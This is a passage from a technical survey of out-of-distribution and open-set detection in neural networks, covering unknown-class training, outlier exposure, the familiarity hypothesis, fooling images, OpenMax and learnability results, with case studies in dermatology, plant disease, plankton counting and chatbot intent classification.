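The second term rewards the network for recognising a case as a rare condition, even when it picks the wrong rare condition. The table gives AUROC on the 65 unseen conditions and accuracy on the 26 known ones. All five networks started from the same large pretrained model.

| Training | AUROC, unseen conditions | Accuracy, known conditions |
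|---|---|---|
| Known conditions only | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One unknown class | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 outlier classes, λ = 0 | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 outlier classes, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 74.0% |

With unlimited data, the sum of the 68 outputs would equal the probability from a single unknown class, since both estimate the chance that a case is an outlier. The improvement must therefore come from what the network learns with limited data. Learning to distinguish the rare conditions probably gives it more detailed features, which would also explain the higher accuracy on known conditions. This training also avoids forcing 68 different diseases into one region of feature space. The second term's weight, λ, has to be small, because with λ = 1, AUROC fell to 0.713 and accuracy to 50.5%.

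AUROC rose with the number of outlier conditions, from 0.731 with 17 to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect further gains from more data, although each step after 34 added less than the one before. The number of cases also grew, from 230 to 1,111, so the experiment can't show whether the added conditions or the added cases mattered more.

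The best system combined five networks with two kinds of pretraining and reached an AUROC of 0.830, a real improvement on 0.721. It still ranks a known condition as more novel than an unseen one about one time in six. Roy and colleagues note that the system might perform somewhat better in a clinic, because some of the rare conditions there would have appeared in training.

They also estimated the total penalty for mistakes, counting 1 for a wrong diagnosis, whether or not the condition was known, and 0.5 for declining to name a known condition. The total was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of the unseen conditions. But unseen conditions made up 44% of the test cases, whereas rare conditions account for only about 20% of cases in the original collection. With fewer unseen conditions, the threshold with the lowest total would be more lenient and catch a smaller share of them.

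### Apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a 2026 study of apple-leaf diseases, produced far better results with a single unknown class. The known classes were healthy leaves and four diseases: scab, rust, powdery mildew and frog-eye leaf spot. The training outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because ordinary ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers from collections not used in training. The AUROCs were as follows.

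| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs, no outliers | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Unknown class | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The unknown class separated leaves from all three groups almost perfectly, and average accuracy across the known classes was 94.4%, compared with 93.4% for the plain network. A network with an unknown class can evidently learn from 1,600 assorted photographs to reject images from collections not used in training.

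The comparison with outlier exposure is less informative because the two networks were trained differently. The unknown-class network started from general ImageNet weights and learned the leaf classes and the outliers together. The outlier-exposure network started from a trained leaf classifier and was adjusted with a much lower learning rate. The unknown-class network also used separate yes-or-no outputs, which raised the AUROC on flowers from 0.415 to 0.794 even without outliers in training. Some of the unknown-class network's lead may come from these differences.

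All the known classes are close-ups of apple leaves, and a car or a patch of fabric is much more like an assorted photograph than like an apple leaf. The study treats flowers as near novelty, but they are still easy to tell from leaves, since even in the plain network, distance to the nearest training features separated the two with an AUROC of 0.81. The study didn't test an unfamiliar leaf disease, which would be a real counterpart to the dermatology test and might differ from scab only in the shape and colour of its spots. The original dataset contained rarer classes and leaves with several diseases, but these were removed to keep the task simple.

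### Plankton counts

Rejecting more unknown inputs can make a counting system less useful. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, studied classifiers that ecologists use to estimate how common each kind of plankton is. On one set of images from the Baltic Sea, a classifier with ten known groups and no unknown class classified unknown organisms and debris with an average confidence of 0.71, and with confidence above 0.90 in 28% of cases. It tended to assign particular unknown kinds to particular known groups, which could create a false appearance of a bloom.

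A strict threshold for rejecting unknown plankton can distort estimates of species shares more than counting the unknowns as known species does. Chen and colleagues measure the distortion as half the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated shares. Suppose a sample is 60% species A, 30% species B and 10% unknown. If the classifier counts every unknown as A, the estimate is 70%, 30% and 0%, and the distortion is 10%. If a strict threshold catches every unknown but also rejects 40% of each known species, the estimate is 36%, 18% and 46%, and the distortion is 36%.

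When Chen and colleagues set a softmax threshold to catch 95% of unknown images, it rejected so many known organisms that their estimated abundance fell sharply on all three datasets. On two datasets, choosing the threshold to minimise distortion on a separate set of samples gave better estimates than accepting a fixed 95% of known images. On the third, accepting 95% was already close to the best threshold. Chen and colleagues used confidence scores rather than a trained unknown class, but any output with a threshold involves the same trade-off between catching unknown inputs and keeping known ones.

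### Out-of-scope requests in dialogue systems

A task-oriented chatbot usually first assigns each message to an intent, such as transferring money or checking the weather. Messages that fit none of its intents are out of scope, and a sensible reply is to say so or ask the user to rephrase. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced CLINC150, the standard benchmark for detecting them, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It has 150 intents in ten domains, with 100 training messages per intent, and 1,200 out-of-scope messages.

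Many of the out-of-scope messages are close to the known intents. For example, the chatbot can text the user's mother, but a request to create a contact for her is out of scope. Some of the messages are crowd workers' failed attempts to write one for a known intent. Others came from prompts on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Larson and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing, and each topic prompt supplied at most four messages. The out-of-scope messages in the test are therefore mostly new kinds of request, although a training prompt and a test prompt could still lead to similar ones.

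The simplest method treats "out of scope" as a 151st intent. Larson and colleagues trained several classifiers this way, including one based on the language model BERT. They compared this method with a classifier that had only the 150 intents and rejected a query when its top probability fell below a threshold. The BERT results were as follows:

| Method | Out-of-scope training messages | Accuracy on known intents | Out-of-scope messages caught |
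|---|---|---|---|
| 151st intent | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| 151st intent | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |

A hundred examples are plenty for an intent such as transferring money, which people ask for in a limited number of ways, but far too few for a class that covers everything else. With 100 examples, the trained class caught fewer out-of-scope messages than a threshold did, although Larson and colleagues still needed some out-of-scope messages to set the threshold. With 250 examples, it caught more. Rasa, a commercial-style chatbot toolkit, caught 66.0% of out-of-scope messages, the most of any classifier, but its accuracy on known intents was only 90.9%.

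Good out-of-scope examples are hard to collect. Only about 69% of the messages that workers wrote to be out of scope actually were, and checking them required someone who knew all 150 intents. Larson and colleagues therefore added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the 250 messages and trained a separate BERT classifier to decide whether a message was in scope. It caught 40.4% of out-of-scope messages, well below the 59.2% from the 151st intent with the 250 messages alone. The two set-ups differ, so the sentences may not be the only cause, but encyclopedia sentences look so unlike chatbot requests that a classifier learns little from them about where the known intents end. Wikipedia sentences had worked well as training outliers in Hendrycks and colleagues' text experiments, where many of the test outliers were easier to tell from the known data.

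Later work has often stopped training a class for out-of-scope messages. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 out-of-scope messages into the test set and trains without them. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) still calls CLINC150 the standard benchmark, but its system rejects a message when it is not similar enough to any known intent. Results from such methods don't show how well a trained out-of-scope class, added as a 151st intent, would work with a modern language model and several thousand carefully chosen examples.

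## Why a network mistakes novel inputs for familiar ones

Nearly every score described so far depends on a network's features. If a novel input produces the same features as a familiar one, it gets the same scores, and no threshold can separate the two. Training shapes the features to separate the labelled categories, including the unknown class if there is one. It doesn't require the network to represent other differences, which may include those that distinguish a new class from the familiar ones.

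### Dogs among the cats

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained to classify three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When the network was shown dogs, its features for them overlapped almost completely with its features for cats. Fur and a face are enough to distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

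The researchers tried to detect the dogs using Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of the nearest known class. Differences count for less in directions where the known features usually vary more. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

An unknown class would help here only if its training outliers forced the network to learn the missing distinction. Wolves or foxes might do that, but ships probably wouldn't. This is probably also why an unknown class trained on cups and skyscrapers missed hamsters.

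A network can mistake a novel input for a known class even when the input doesn't look like that class. Another network in the same paper learned only cars and trucks, and its confidence on dogs was indistinguishable from its confidence on trucks. Whatever features it used to tell trucks from cars also led it to classify dogs as trucks. The problem also affects networks with many classes. One trained on all 1,000 standard ImageNet classes was about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on ordinary test pictures.

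### What an oracle can recover

To measure how well a trained network's features separate known inputs from novel ones, the researchers trained a linear classifier on those features, using examples of both. They call this classifier an oracle. A real detector has no examples of the novel inputs it will meet. The researchers used four networks trained on ImageNet and tested the oracle on new images from the same sources. It still made errors on the harder outlier sets, and they treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as the minimum error for any detector using those features.

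The floor is not strict, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If novel inputs lay on both sides of the known ones, the oracle would do little better than guessing, while a distance-based detector could succeed. In the paper's experiments, however, the oracle consistently beat the best detector.

Much of the gap between the two came from features that were irrelevant to the novel inputs. Suppose that a single known class has a standard deviation of 1 in every feature direction, and that a novel class differs from it by 4 in just one direction. Distance along that direction alone gives an AUROC of 0.995. Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared distances in all directions, so it still includes the useful one, but random variation in the others obscures the difference. With 32 directions the AUROC falls to about 0.88, and with 768 to about 0.61.

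The researchers found a similar effect in real networks. They kept only the main directions of variation in the combined known and novel features, using the number of directions that worked best on each outlier set. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformer networks, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

The improvement did not carry over from one outlier set to another. For one network, the directions that best detected ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from object classes outside the standard 1,000, made detection worse on textures and on nature photographs from iNaturalist. A developer who doesn't know what the novel inputs will be therefore can't tell which directions to keep.

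Training outliers supply some of this knowledge. An unknown class learns large weights for the directions that separate its training outliers from the known classes, but training does little to increase its weights for other directions. Suppose that, in the example above, the outliers differed from the known class in the first direction and the novel class differed in the second. An unknown output that used only the first direction would have an AUROC of 0.5 on the novel class, even if it were almost perfect on the outliers.

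### The familiarity hypothesis

Ordinary classifiers often detect novel inputs fairly well without training on outliers. One explanation, the familiarity hypothesis of 2022, is that a novel input gets a low top logit mainly because it lacks familiar features, and only to a small extent because the network detects something new.

A logit is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the logit for "bird" gets 3 points from a beak, 3 from feathers and 2 from wings, for a total of 8. An aeroplane has only the wings, so it gets 2. Its engines are strong evidence that it isn't a bird, but they don't affect the logit if no feature responds to engines.

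Proponents of the hypothesis trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. On average, about ten features exceeded 1 for a picture from a known class, compared with about six for a picture from a novel one. This fits the 2018 observation by Dhamija and colleagues that feature vectors are shorter for novel inputs.

A second experiment used PASCAL VOC photographs, with eight known classes, such as dogs and trains, and seven novel ones, such as cats and buses. The researchers blurred the object in each known picture to find which features responded to it, then examined why novel pictures got lower logits. In the novel picture with the lowest top logit, the features that had responded to blurring lowered that logit by about 7.5 from its usual value. Weaker activity in features that normally signal a known object accounted for 6.2 of this drop. Across all 857 novel pictures,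 such features explained almost all the variation in the score.

The hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a known object will make it seem novel. Blurring the known objects but leaving the novel ones sharp lowered AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540. This is weak support, because almost any theory predicts that a blurred object is harder to recognise.

In a more informative test, the researchers chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as novel. They trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. For both networks, they scored each input by the largest of its ten known-class logits. AUROC on the novel classes was 0.757 for the first network and 0.886 for the second. The score ignored the outputs for the 80 extra classes, so the gain must have come from better features. Better features probably also explain the gain when Roy and colleagues'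 dermatology classifier was trained to label rare conditions separately.

If the hypothesis is right, a network should fail to flag a picture that contains both a familiar and a novel object. In a photograph of a car beside an elephant, the car would activate its usual features and keep the logit for "car" high, so the score would not reveal the elephant. The researchers did not test this case, since they had removed pictures with several objects from their PASCAL experiment. They suggest running an object detector first and scoring each object separately, which works only if the detector finds the unfamiliar object.

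A network can also make the opposite error and mistake a familiar input for a novel one, for example when a picture shows two familiar objects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examined ImageNet pictures that people had judged to have more than one correct label. Networks were much less certain about these pictures than about other known ones, and scores based on that uncertainty separated them from novel pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

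Another approach trains several networks, or estimates a range of plausible weights for one network, and treats disagreement among the predictions as a sign of novelty. The paper argues that such disagreement reflects a shortage of data from the known classes. As training data accumulate, the plausible weights converge, but novel inputs remain just as novel. In a test with three known classes, detection of novel inputs got worse as the training set grew.

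That test kept the features fixed and varied only the last layer, whose weights a large dataset can determine precisely. The objection is weaker for whole networks, which can fit the known data equally well and still disagree elsewhere, as the two formulas for the log-odds did at −8. The familiarity hypothesis implies that an ensemble won't help much unless its members learn different features.

### Better classifiers are better at rejection

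Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks that were better at naming their known classes were also better at rejecting others. They trained networks by three methods on standard open-set benchmarks, and the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unseen ones was 0.95.

Part of that figure probably reflects the datasets. Both classification and rejection are easy on handwritten digits and hard on Tiny ImageNet, so pooling the datasets would produce a correlation even if better training had no effect. A comparison on ImageNet avoids this problem because it uses the same test for every network. Across several network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unseen classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within the ResNet family alone, it was 0.99 or higher for both.

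Vaze and colleagues also improved the classifiers themselves, with longer training, more varied alterations of the training pictures and slightly softened labels. On a Tiny ImageNet test with 20 known classes and 180 unseen ones, the AUROC of the top softmax probability rose from a previously published 0.577 to 0.827. Using the largest logit instead gave 0.830. Across six benchmarks, the largest logit slightly outperformed the best specialised methods on average. When they retrained a leading specialised method with the same improvements, it performed almost the same on average as the largest logit.

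One proposed explanation for why more accurate networks are better at detecting novel inputs is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Minimising cross-entropy on unlimited data would produce a calibrated classifier, so a more accurate network should be closer to that ideal, and its low confidence should be a more reliable sign of a novel input. But calibration concerns only inputs from the known classes. A perfectly calibrated classifier of cats and trucks could still give every dog a 99% probability of being a cat. The familiarity hypothesis suggests a better explanation, which is that an accurate network has learned more specific features, and fewer novel objects activate them.

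Classifiers that are more accurate on known classes tend to be better at rejecting unseen ones, but even a good classifier may have trouble when the unseen classes resemble the known ones. Vaze and colleagues tested this with the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which sorts unseen classes by their similarity to the known ones. For birds, they measured similarity using labelled attributes such as bill shape and breast colour. A network that named known bird species with 86.2% accuracy separated them from the less similar unseen species with an AUROC of 0.883, and from the more similar ones with an AUROC of 0.793. For ImageNet, the figures were 0.787 and 0.728.

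Later work criticised the reliance on AUROC because it doesn't measure accuracy on the known classes. *OpenAUC* (2022) points out that reporting accuracy alongside AUROC doesn't solve the problem, because accuracy still counts a known input as correct when the classifier names it correctly but the detector then rejects it.

In all three of Bisgin and colleagues' ImageNet tests, scoring by the largest logit gave the highest AUROC, but OpenMax did better at strict thresholds in the dog test. In the mixed test, the highest AUROC on novel classes was 0.849, from a network that had an extra class and was scored by its largest logit. At a threshold that accepted 1% of novel pictures, this network correctly classified 24% of the known pictures. A network trained with a uniform target and scored by its top probability correctly classified 29%, despite a lower AUROC of 0.834.

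This criticism matters for choosing a score, but it is a weaker objection to the link between accuracy and rejection, because AUROC measures rejection separately from accuracy, while the open-set classification rate combines the two.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* surveyed 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75% accuracy, and tracked it less closely above that. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports average accuracies of only 55% to 74% on three known seizure types, and an AUROC of 0.642 for the energy score on unknown types. It attributes the weak detection partly to the weak classifier, although the recordings may be hard to tell apart, which would hurt both classification and detection.

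Some recent methods try to improve the features directly. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to group each known class into a compact cluster far from the others, leaving the space between them for novel inputs. It pulls an example more strongly towards its own class if the example lies close to a competing one. This improved several existing methods by up to 4.7% on the Semantic Shift Benchmark. However, compact clusters help only if novel inputs fall outside them. If cats are a known class and the network represents novel dogs identically, a tighter cat cluster will still contain the dogs.

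### Scale and broad pretraining

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also applied the oracle to twelve networks of increasing size, some of them broadly pretrained, and found that features distinguishing ImageNet-OOD from the known classes emerged very slowly as size increased. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95. The best of six practical detectors scored well below the oracle, so the detectors also failed to use much of the information in the features.

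Training such a network further on the known classes can undo some of the benefit. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2 was a strong detector without further training, but did worse on three of four outlier sets after fine-tuning on the standard ImageNet classes. This would make sense if training for a narrower task discards distinctions that the task doesn't need. The effect may depend on the kind of novelty, because earlier studies found that fine-tuning helped with novel inputs that resemble the known classes.

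Results from 2026 are considerably better. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, unchanged and measured Mahalanobis distance from the average of all the known features, without class labels. The known data were CIFAR-10 in the first column of results and 200 ImageNet classes in the other two. SSB-hard is the harder ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and NINCO is another near-novelty set.

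| Size of DINOv3 | CIFAR-100 | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, a second detector using the large network scored 0.943. In 2018, a small network trained with outlier exposure had scored 0.757 on the same pair, so better features achieved far more than training outliers had.

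The same pattern held for text. Mahalanobis distance detected CLINC150's out-of-scope requests with an AUROC of 0.791 using BERT's features, 0.856 using features from the smallest Qwen3 language model tested, and 0.903 using features from the largest, which has four billion parameters.

As with earlier pretrained networks, DINOv3's pretraining data probably included many of the supposedly novel classes, although the detector itself was trained only on features of known inputs.

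Barkley and colleagues also compared Mahalanobis distance with a small model that learns the local shape of the known features. Their average AUROCs on the two ImageNet tests differed by 0.093 with the small DINOv3 and by only 0.005 with the large one. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as features improve. However, the study did not include an oracle, and two detectors with similar scores can both miss information that an oracle would find.

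The success of Mahalanobis distance complicates some of the evidence for the familiarity hypothesis. Proponents of the hypothesis had predicted that the largest logit would beat Mahalanobis distance, because a logit uses only the features relevant to its class. In their test with six known CIFAR-10 classes, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.883 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.597. But their networks had learned from the known classes alone, so most of the feature directions the logits did not use may have contained little besides noise. A broadly pretrained network has useful information in many more directions.

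Even recent detectors struggle with novel inputs that closely resemble known ones. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a second signal to existing scores. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures, its best combination with the ConvNeXt-B network still accepted 62.6% of SSB-hard pictures and 15.9% of iNaturalist pictures. This difference depends on the score as well as the pictures, since the energy score alone did worse on iNaturalist than on SSB-hard.

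Some reported progress may also be illusory. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces an inflated gain in detection to cues about which dataset a picture came from. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) makes that shortcut harder to use by drawing its novel pictures from ImageNet's own validation set, which researchers normally use to test ImageNet classifiers. It tested 21 detection scores on conventional classifiers, including one built on a 6.7-billion-parameter version of DINOv3. Scores related to Mahalanobis distance worked best on six of the eight networks, but every combination of score and network accepted most of the novel pictures at the 95% threshold. The DINOv3 classifier accepted the fewest, 64.4%, although it named the known classes with 90.1% accuracy.

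## What can be guaranteed about arbitrary inputs

The experiments so far show how detectors handle outliers that researchers chose for testing. A guarantee about arbitrary inputs would also have to cover images nobody has collected, including ones designed to fool the network. Every such guarantee depends on either making an assumption about the data or allowing the network to reject inputs often.

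### Confidence far from the training data

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output 0 otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, every class score is a linear function of the network's input. Each on-off pattern applies in a convex region, so a straight line that leaves a region never re-enters it. Because there are finitely many patterns, a straight line outward from the origin eventually stays in one region.

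In that final region every score has the form a + bt, where t is the distance travelled. The score with the largest slope b exceeds the others by a margin that grows with t, so its softmax probability approaches 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for almost every direction. The only condition is that no two outputs have identical linear coefficients in a region, and ordinary training almost never violates it.

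The theorem doesn't determine which output wins. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs has an "unknown" output, and its scores along some direction are

- cat: 2 + 0.5t
- dog: 1 + 0.3t
- unknown: 5 + 0.4t

At t = 10, where the training outliers happen to lie, "unknown" gets a probability of 88%. "Cat" is equally probable at t = 30 and has 99.9% at t = 100. An unknown score of 3 + 0.6t would fit those outliers equally well, since it also gives 88% at t = 10, but it would keep "unknown" more probable than "cat" at every greater distance.

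Hein and colleagues remark that a reject option obviously doesn't help. This is true of a threshold on the top probability, since no such threshold rejects an input that the network classifies as a cat with 99.9% probability. Outlier exposure has the same problem, because its uniform prediction eventually fails as inputs move away from the data in almost every direction. An extra output for "unknown" can do better, at least in principle. If the input is a single number x, two ReLU units can compute |x|, and an unknown score of |x| exceeds any constant class score once x is far enough from zero on either side. But the unknown score must grow fastest in every direction, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this beyond the outermost training outliers.

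Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but the problem still occurs in practice. Hein and colleagues multiplied random-noise images by a growing factor until a CIFAR-10 network assigned some class 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 8.1. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

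Some other designs do come with a guarantee. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training example adds to the class scores an amount that shrinks rapidly with distance, so all the scores approach 0 far from the data and softmax becomes uniform. Hein and colleagues prove that each of the K probabilities is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

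where γ sets how fast the contributions shrink and A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability lies between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.6. Making A a hundred times larger moves this only to 3.4.

The guarantee covers only inputs far from the training data, where distance is measured in the network's input space. For raw images, this distance is a poor measure of novelty, because a new photograph of a cat can differ from every training photograph in most of its pixels. Hein and colleagues described achieving a similar result for ordinary neural networks as a very important open problem.

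### Fooling images and retraining

An obvious response to a network's confident mistakes is to collect the inputs that caused them, label those inputs "unknown" and retrain. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They generated the images with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly altered images at random and kept the highest-scoring one for each class. One version changed individual pixels, and the other evolved small programs that draw regular patterns.

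After 200 generations, both versions had produced unrecognisable images that a digit network classified with a median confidence of 99.99%. For a network trained on ImageNet, the patterns reached a median confidence of 88.1%. They often contained a few distinctive details of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". This fits the familiarity hypothesis, since a few familiar features were enough for a high score.

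Nguyen and colleagues then added an eleventh class to the digit network's training set, made up of 6,000 images that had fooled the network, to match the size of each digit class. They retrained the network, evolved new images to fool it, added 1,000 of those to the training set and repeated the process. By the fifteenth network, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but they could still evolve new ones that fooled the network with 99.99% confidence.

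Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. With 9,000 fooling images added as a 1,001st class, the network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The class needed about seven times as many images as an ordinary one. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that computer-drawn patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 patterns from another website in the fooling class, although people had bred those to look like recognisable objects. It had evidently learned the style of the pattern generator, so the result is weak evidence about fooling images made in other ways.

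Hein and colleagues trained networks to give a uniform prediction on smoothed noise. In a second version, they trained on the worst image they could find near each noise image, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average top probability for networks trained on CIFAR-10, which was about 0.95 on CIFAR-10 images.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst cases near noise |
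|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on noise alone left highly confident mistakes near the noise images. Worst-case training removed nearly all of the mistakes that a longer search could find, but the search could have missed others. A certificate would need an upper bound on the network's confidence across the whole neighbourhood of each image, and even that would cover only inputs near noise. The last row shows that neither version of training affected near novelty.

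### OpenMax and open-space risk

OpenMax limits which inputs the classifier accepts, whatever the outliers look like. Bendale and Boult (2015) introduced it in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* to control open-space risk, the risk of giving known labels to inputs far from the training data. Softmax doesn't limit this risk, because raising the highest class score always raises that class's probability, however unusual the scores become.

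OpenMax works on the vector of class scores just before softmax. It averages these vectors over the correctly classified training examples of each class, then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances from that average. For a new input, the fitted curve converts the distance from a class's average into a probability of being an outlier. OpenMax removes a corresponding share of the class's score, gives it to an "unknown" output and applies softmax to all K + 1 scores. (The formula printed in the paper shrinks the scores of nearby inputs instead, contrary to the text.)

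The letter B from the earlier example scored 3 for "8", 0 for "3" and −3 for the other digits. If its distance from a typical 8 implies a 90% chance of being an outlier, and OpenMax adjusts only the highest-scoring class, the score for "8" falls to 0.3 and "unknown" gets 2.7. Softmax then gives "unknown" 84% and "8" 8%. With a 10% chance of being an outlier, the two percentages would be reversed.

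Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open-space risk in the space of score vectors. Bounding the acceptance region in that space also deals with the ReLU problem, because the scores grow without limit along almost every input direction and so eventually leave the region.

However, the bound does not limit which inputs can produce the accepted scores. An unfamiliar shark may have nearly the same scores as a hammerhead, and Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax is unlikely to reject unknown classes that differ only slightly from known ones. They expected fooling images to be harder to make, since an attacker would have to get the scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes roughly right. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) did this by adjusting images to imitate a target's internal features directly. OpenMax resisted traditional attacks better than softmax but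 could be just as vulnerable to this one.

OpenMax was still useful on inputs that nobody had designed to beat it. Bendale and Boult tested it on 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of unseen classes and 15,000 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. It handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the total) than softmax with its best threshold. They tuned its settings partly on a sample of unseen classes, so this result, unlike the bound, depended on having some outliers.

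### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) use learning theory to study whether any training procedure could succeed at detecting novel inputs, whatever the design of the network. In their setting, a learner sees labelled examples of the known classes and no outliers, and must produce a classifier with K + 1 labels. The test data mix known and novel inputs in an unknown proportion. Detection is learnable if one procedure gets arbitrarily close to the best available classifier as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted combination of known and novel data.

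Detection is not learnable if every combination of known and novel distributions is permitted. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and novel ones between 1 and 3, so the two groups can't be told apart between 1 and 2. If 10% of test inputs are novel, the best rule accepts everything up to 2 and is wrong on 5% of inputs. If 90% are novel, the best rule rejects everything above 1 and is again wrong on 5%, while accepting everything up to 2 would be wrong on 45%. The training data are identical in both cases, so even with more data, a learner would have no basis for choosing between the rules.

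Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even when known and novel inputs never overlap. It applies to families of classifiers that can accept infinitely many inputs and have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for ordinary classification to be learnable. It isn't enough here because the novel inputs may lie in small gaps between the known ones, and one can't tell real gaps from those due to chance from a finite sample.

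*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the second problem remains even with no restriction on the classifier and no fixed limit on the number of training examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends both impossibility results to AUROC, so choosing a threshold isn't the only difficulty.

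Including outliers in the training data would not remove these obstacles, because they would cover only some kinds of novel input. The simplest assumption that makes detection possible is that every novel input is more than some distance τ from every possible known input. A learner that accepts an input only when it lies within τ of a training example will then never accept a novel input, and it will wrongly reject fewer known inputs as the training examples fill in the known region. Fang and colleagues define far novelty by such a gap and show that detection is then learnable under suitable conditions. Near novelty may involve overlap between known and novel inputs, so its detection may not be learnable.

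This can take an enormous number of examples. Suppose the known inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, τ is 0.1, and distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate. Dividing the cube into cells 0.1 wide gives 100 cells in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten, and the learner needs an example in nearly every cell. Real images occupy a much smaller part of the space, which is why distance-based detectors can work at all. The developer must also know that the gap exists in whatever space the detector uses, and there was no gap in the feature space of the network that gave dogs the same features as cats.

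Garov and Chaudhuri find that smoothness can replace the gap when the two groups don't overlap. The density of either the known or the novel inputs only has to change gradually, within a known limit. Detection is also learnable if the known inputs have a density and form a convex region, so that anything lying between two known inputs is also known. This is a strange assumption for a classifier of dissimilar classes, such as cats and lorries. PROSER assumes nearly the opposite, since it trains on blends of known classes as examples of "unknown". With a gap or a smooth density, and a limit on how widely the known inputs are spread, a developer can calculate a sufficient sample size in advance. Without the limit on spread, the learner still eventually stops with a good rule, but nobody can say beforehand how much data it will need.

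Fang and colleagues also prove that a large enough network can learn to detect non-overlapping novel inputs if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible CIFAR-sized images with 256 levels per colour. The theorem is of little practical use because a guarantee that relies on finiteness alone may require a sample on that scale.

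### Unlabelled inputs from deployment

The unlabelled inputs that WOODS uses for training can also support a guarantee. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a survey of freshwater insects. Biologists have clean examples of the known species, plus new samples in which some share α of the insects belongs to other species. They want an alarm to flag, say, 95% of the insects from those other species. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the result holds with high probability and within a stated margin.

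Any detector that gives higher scores to stranger insects will do. If F₀(s), Fₘ(s) and Fₐ(s) are the shares of known, mixed and novel insects that score s or less, then

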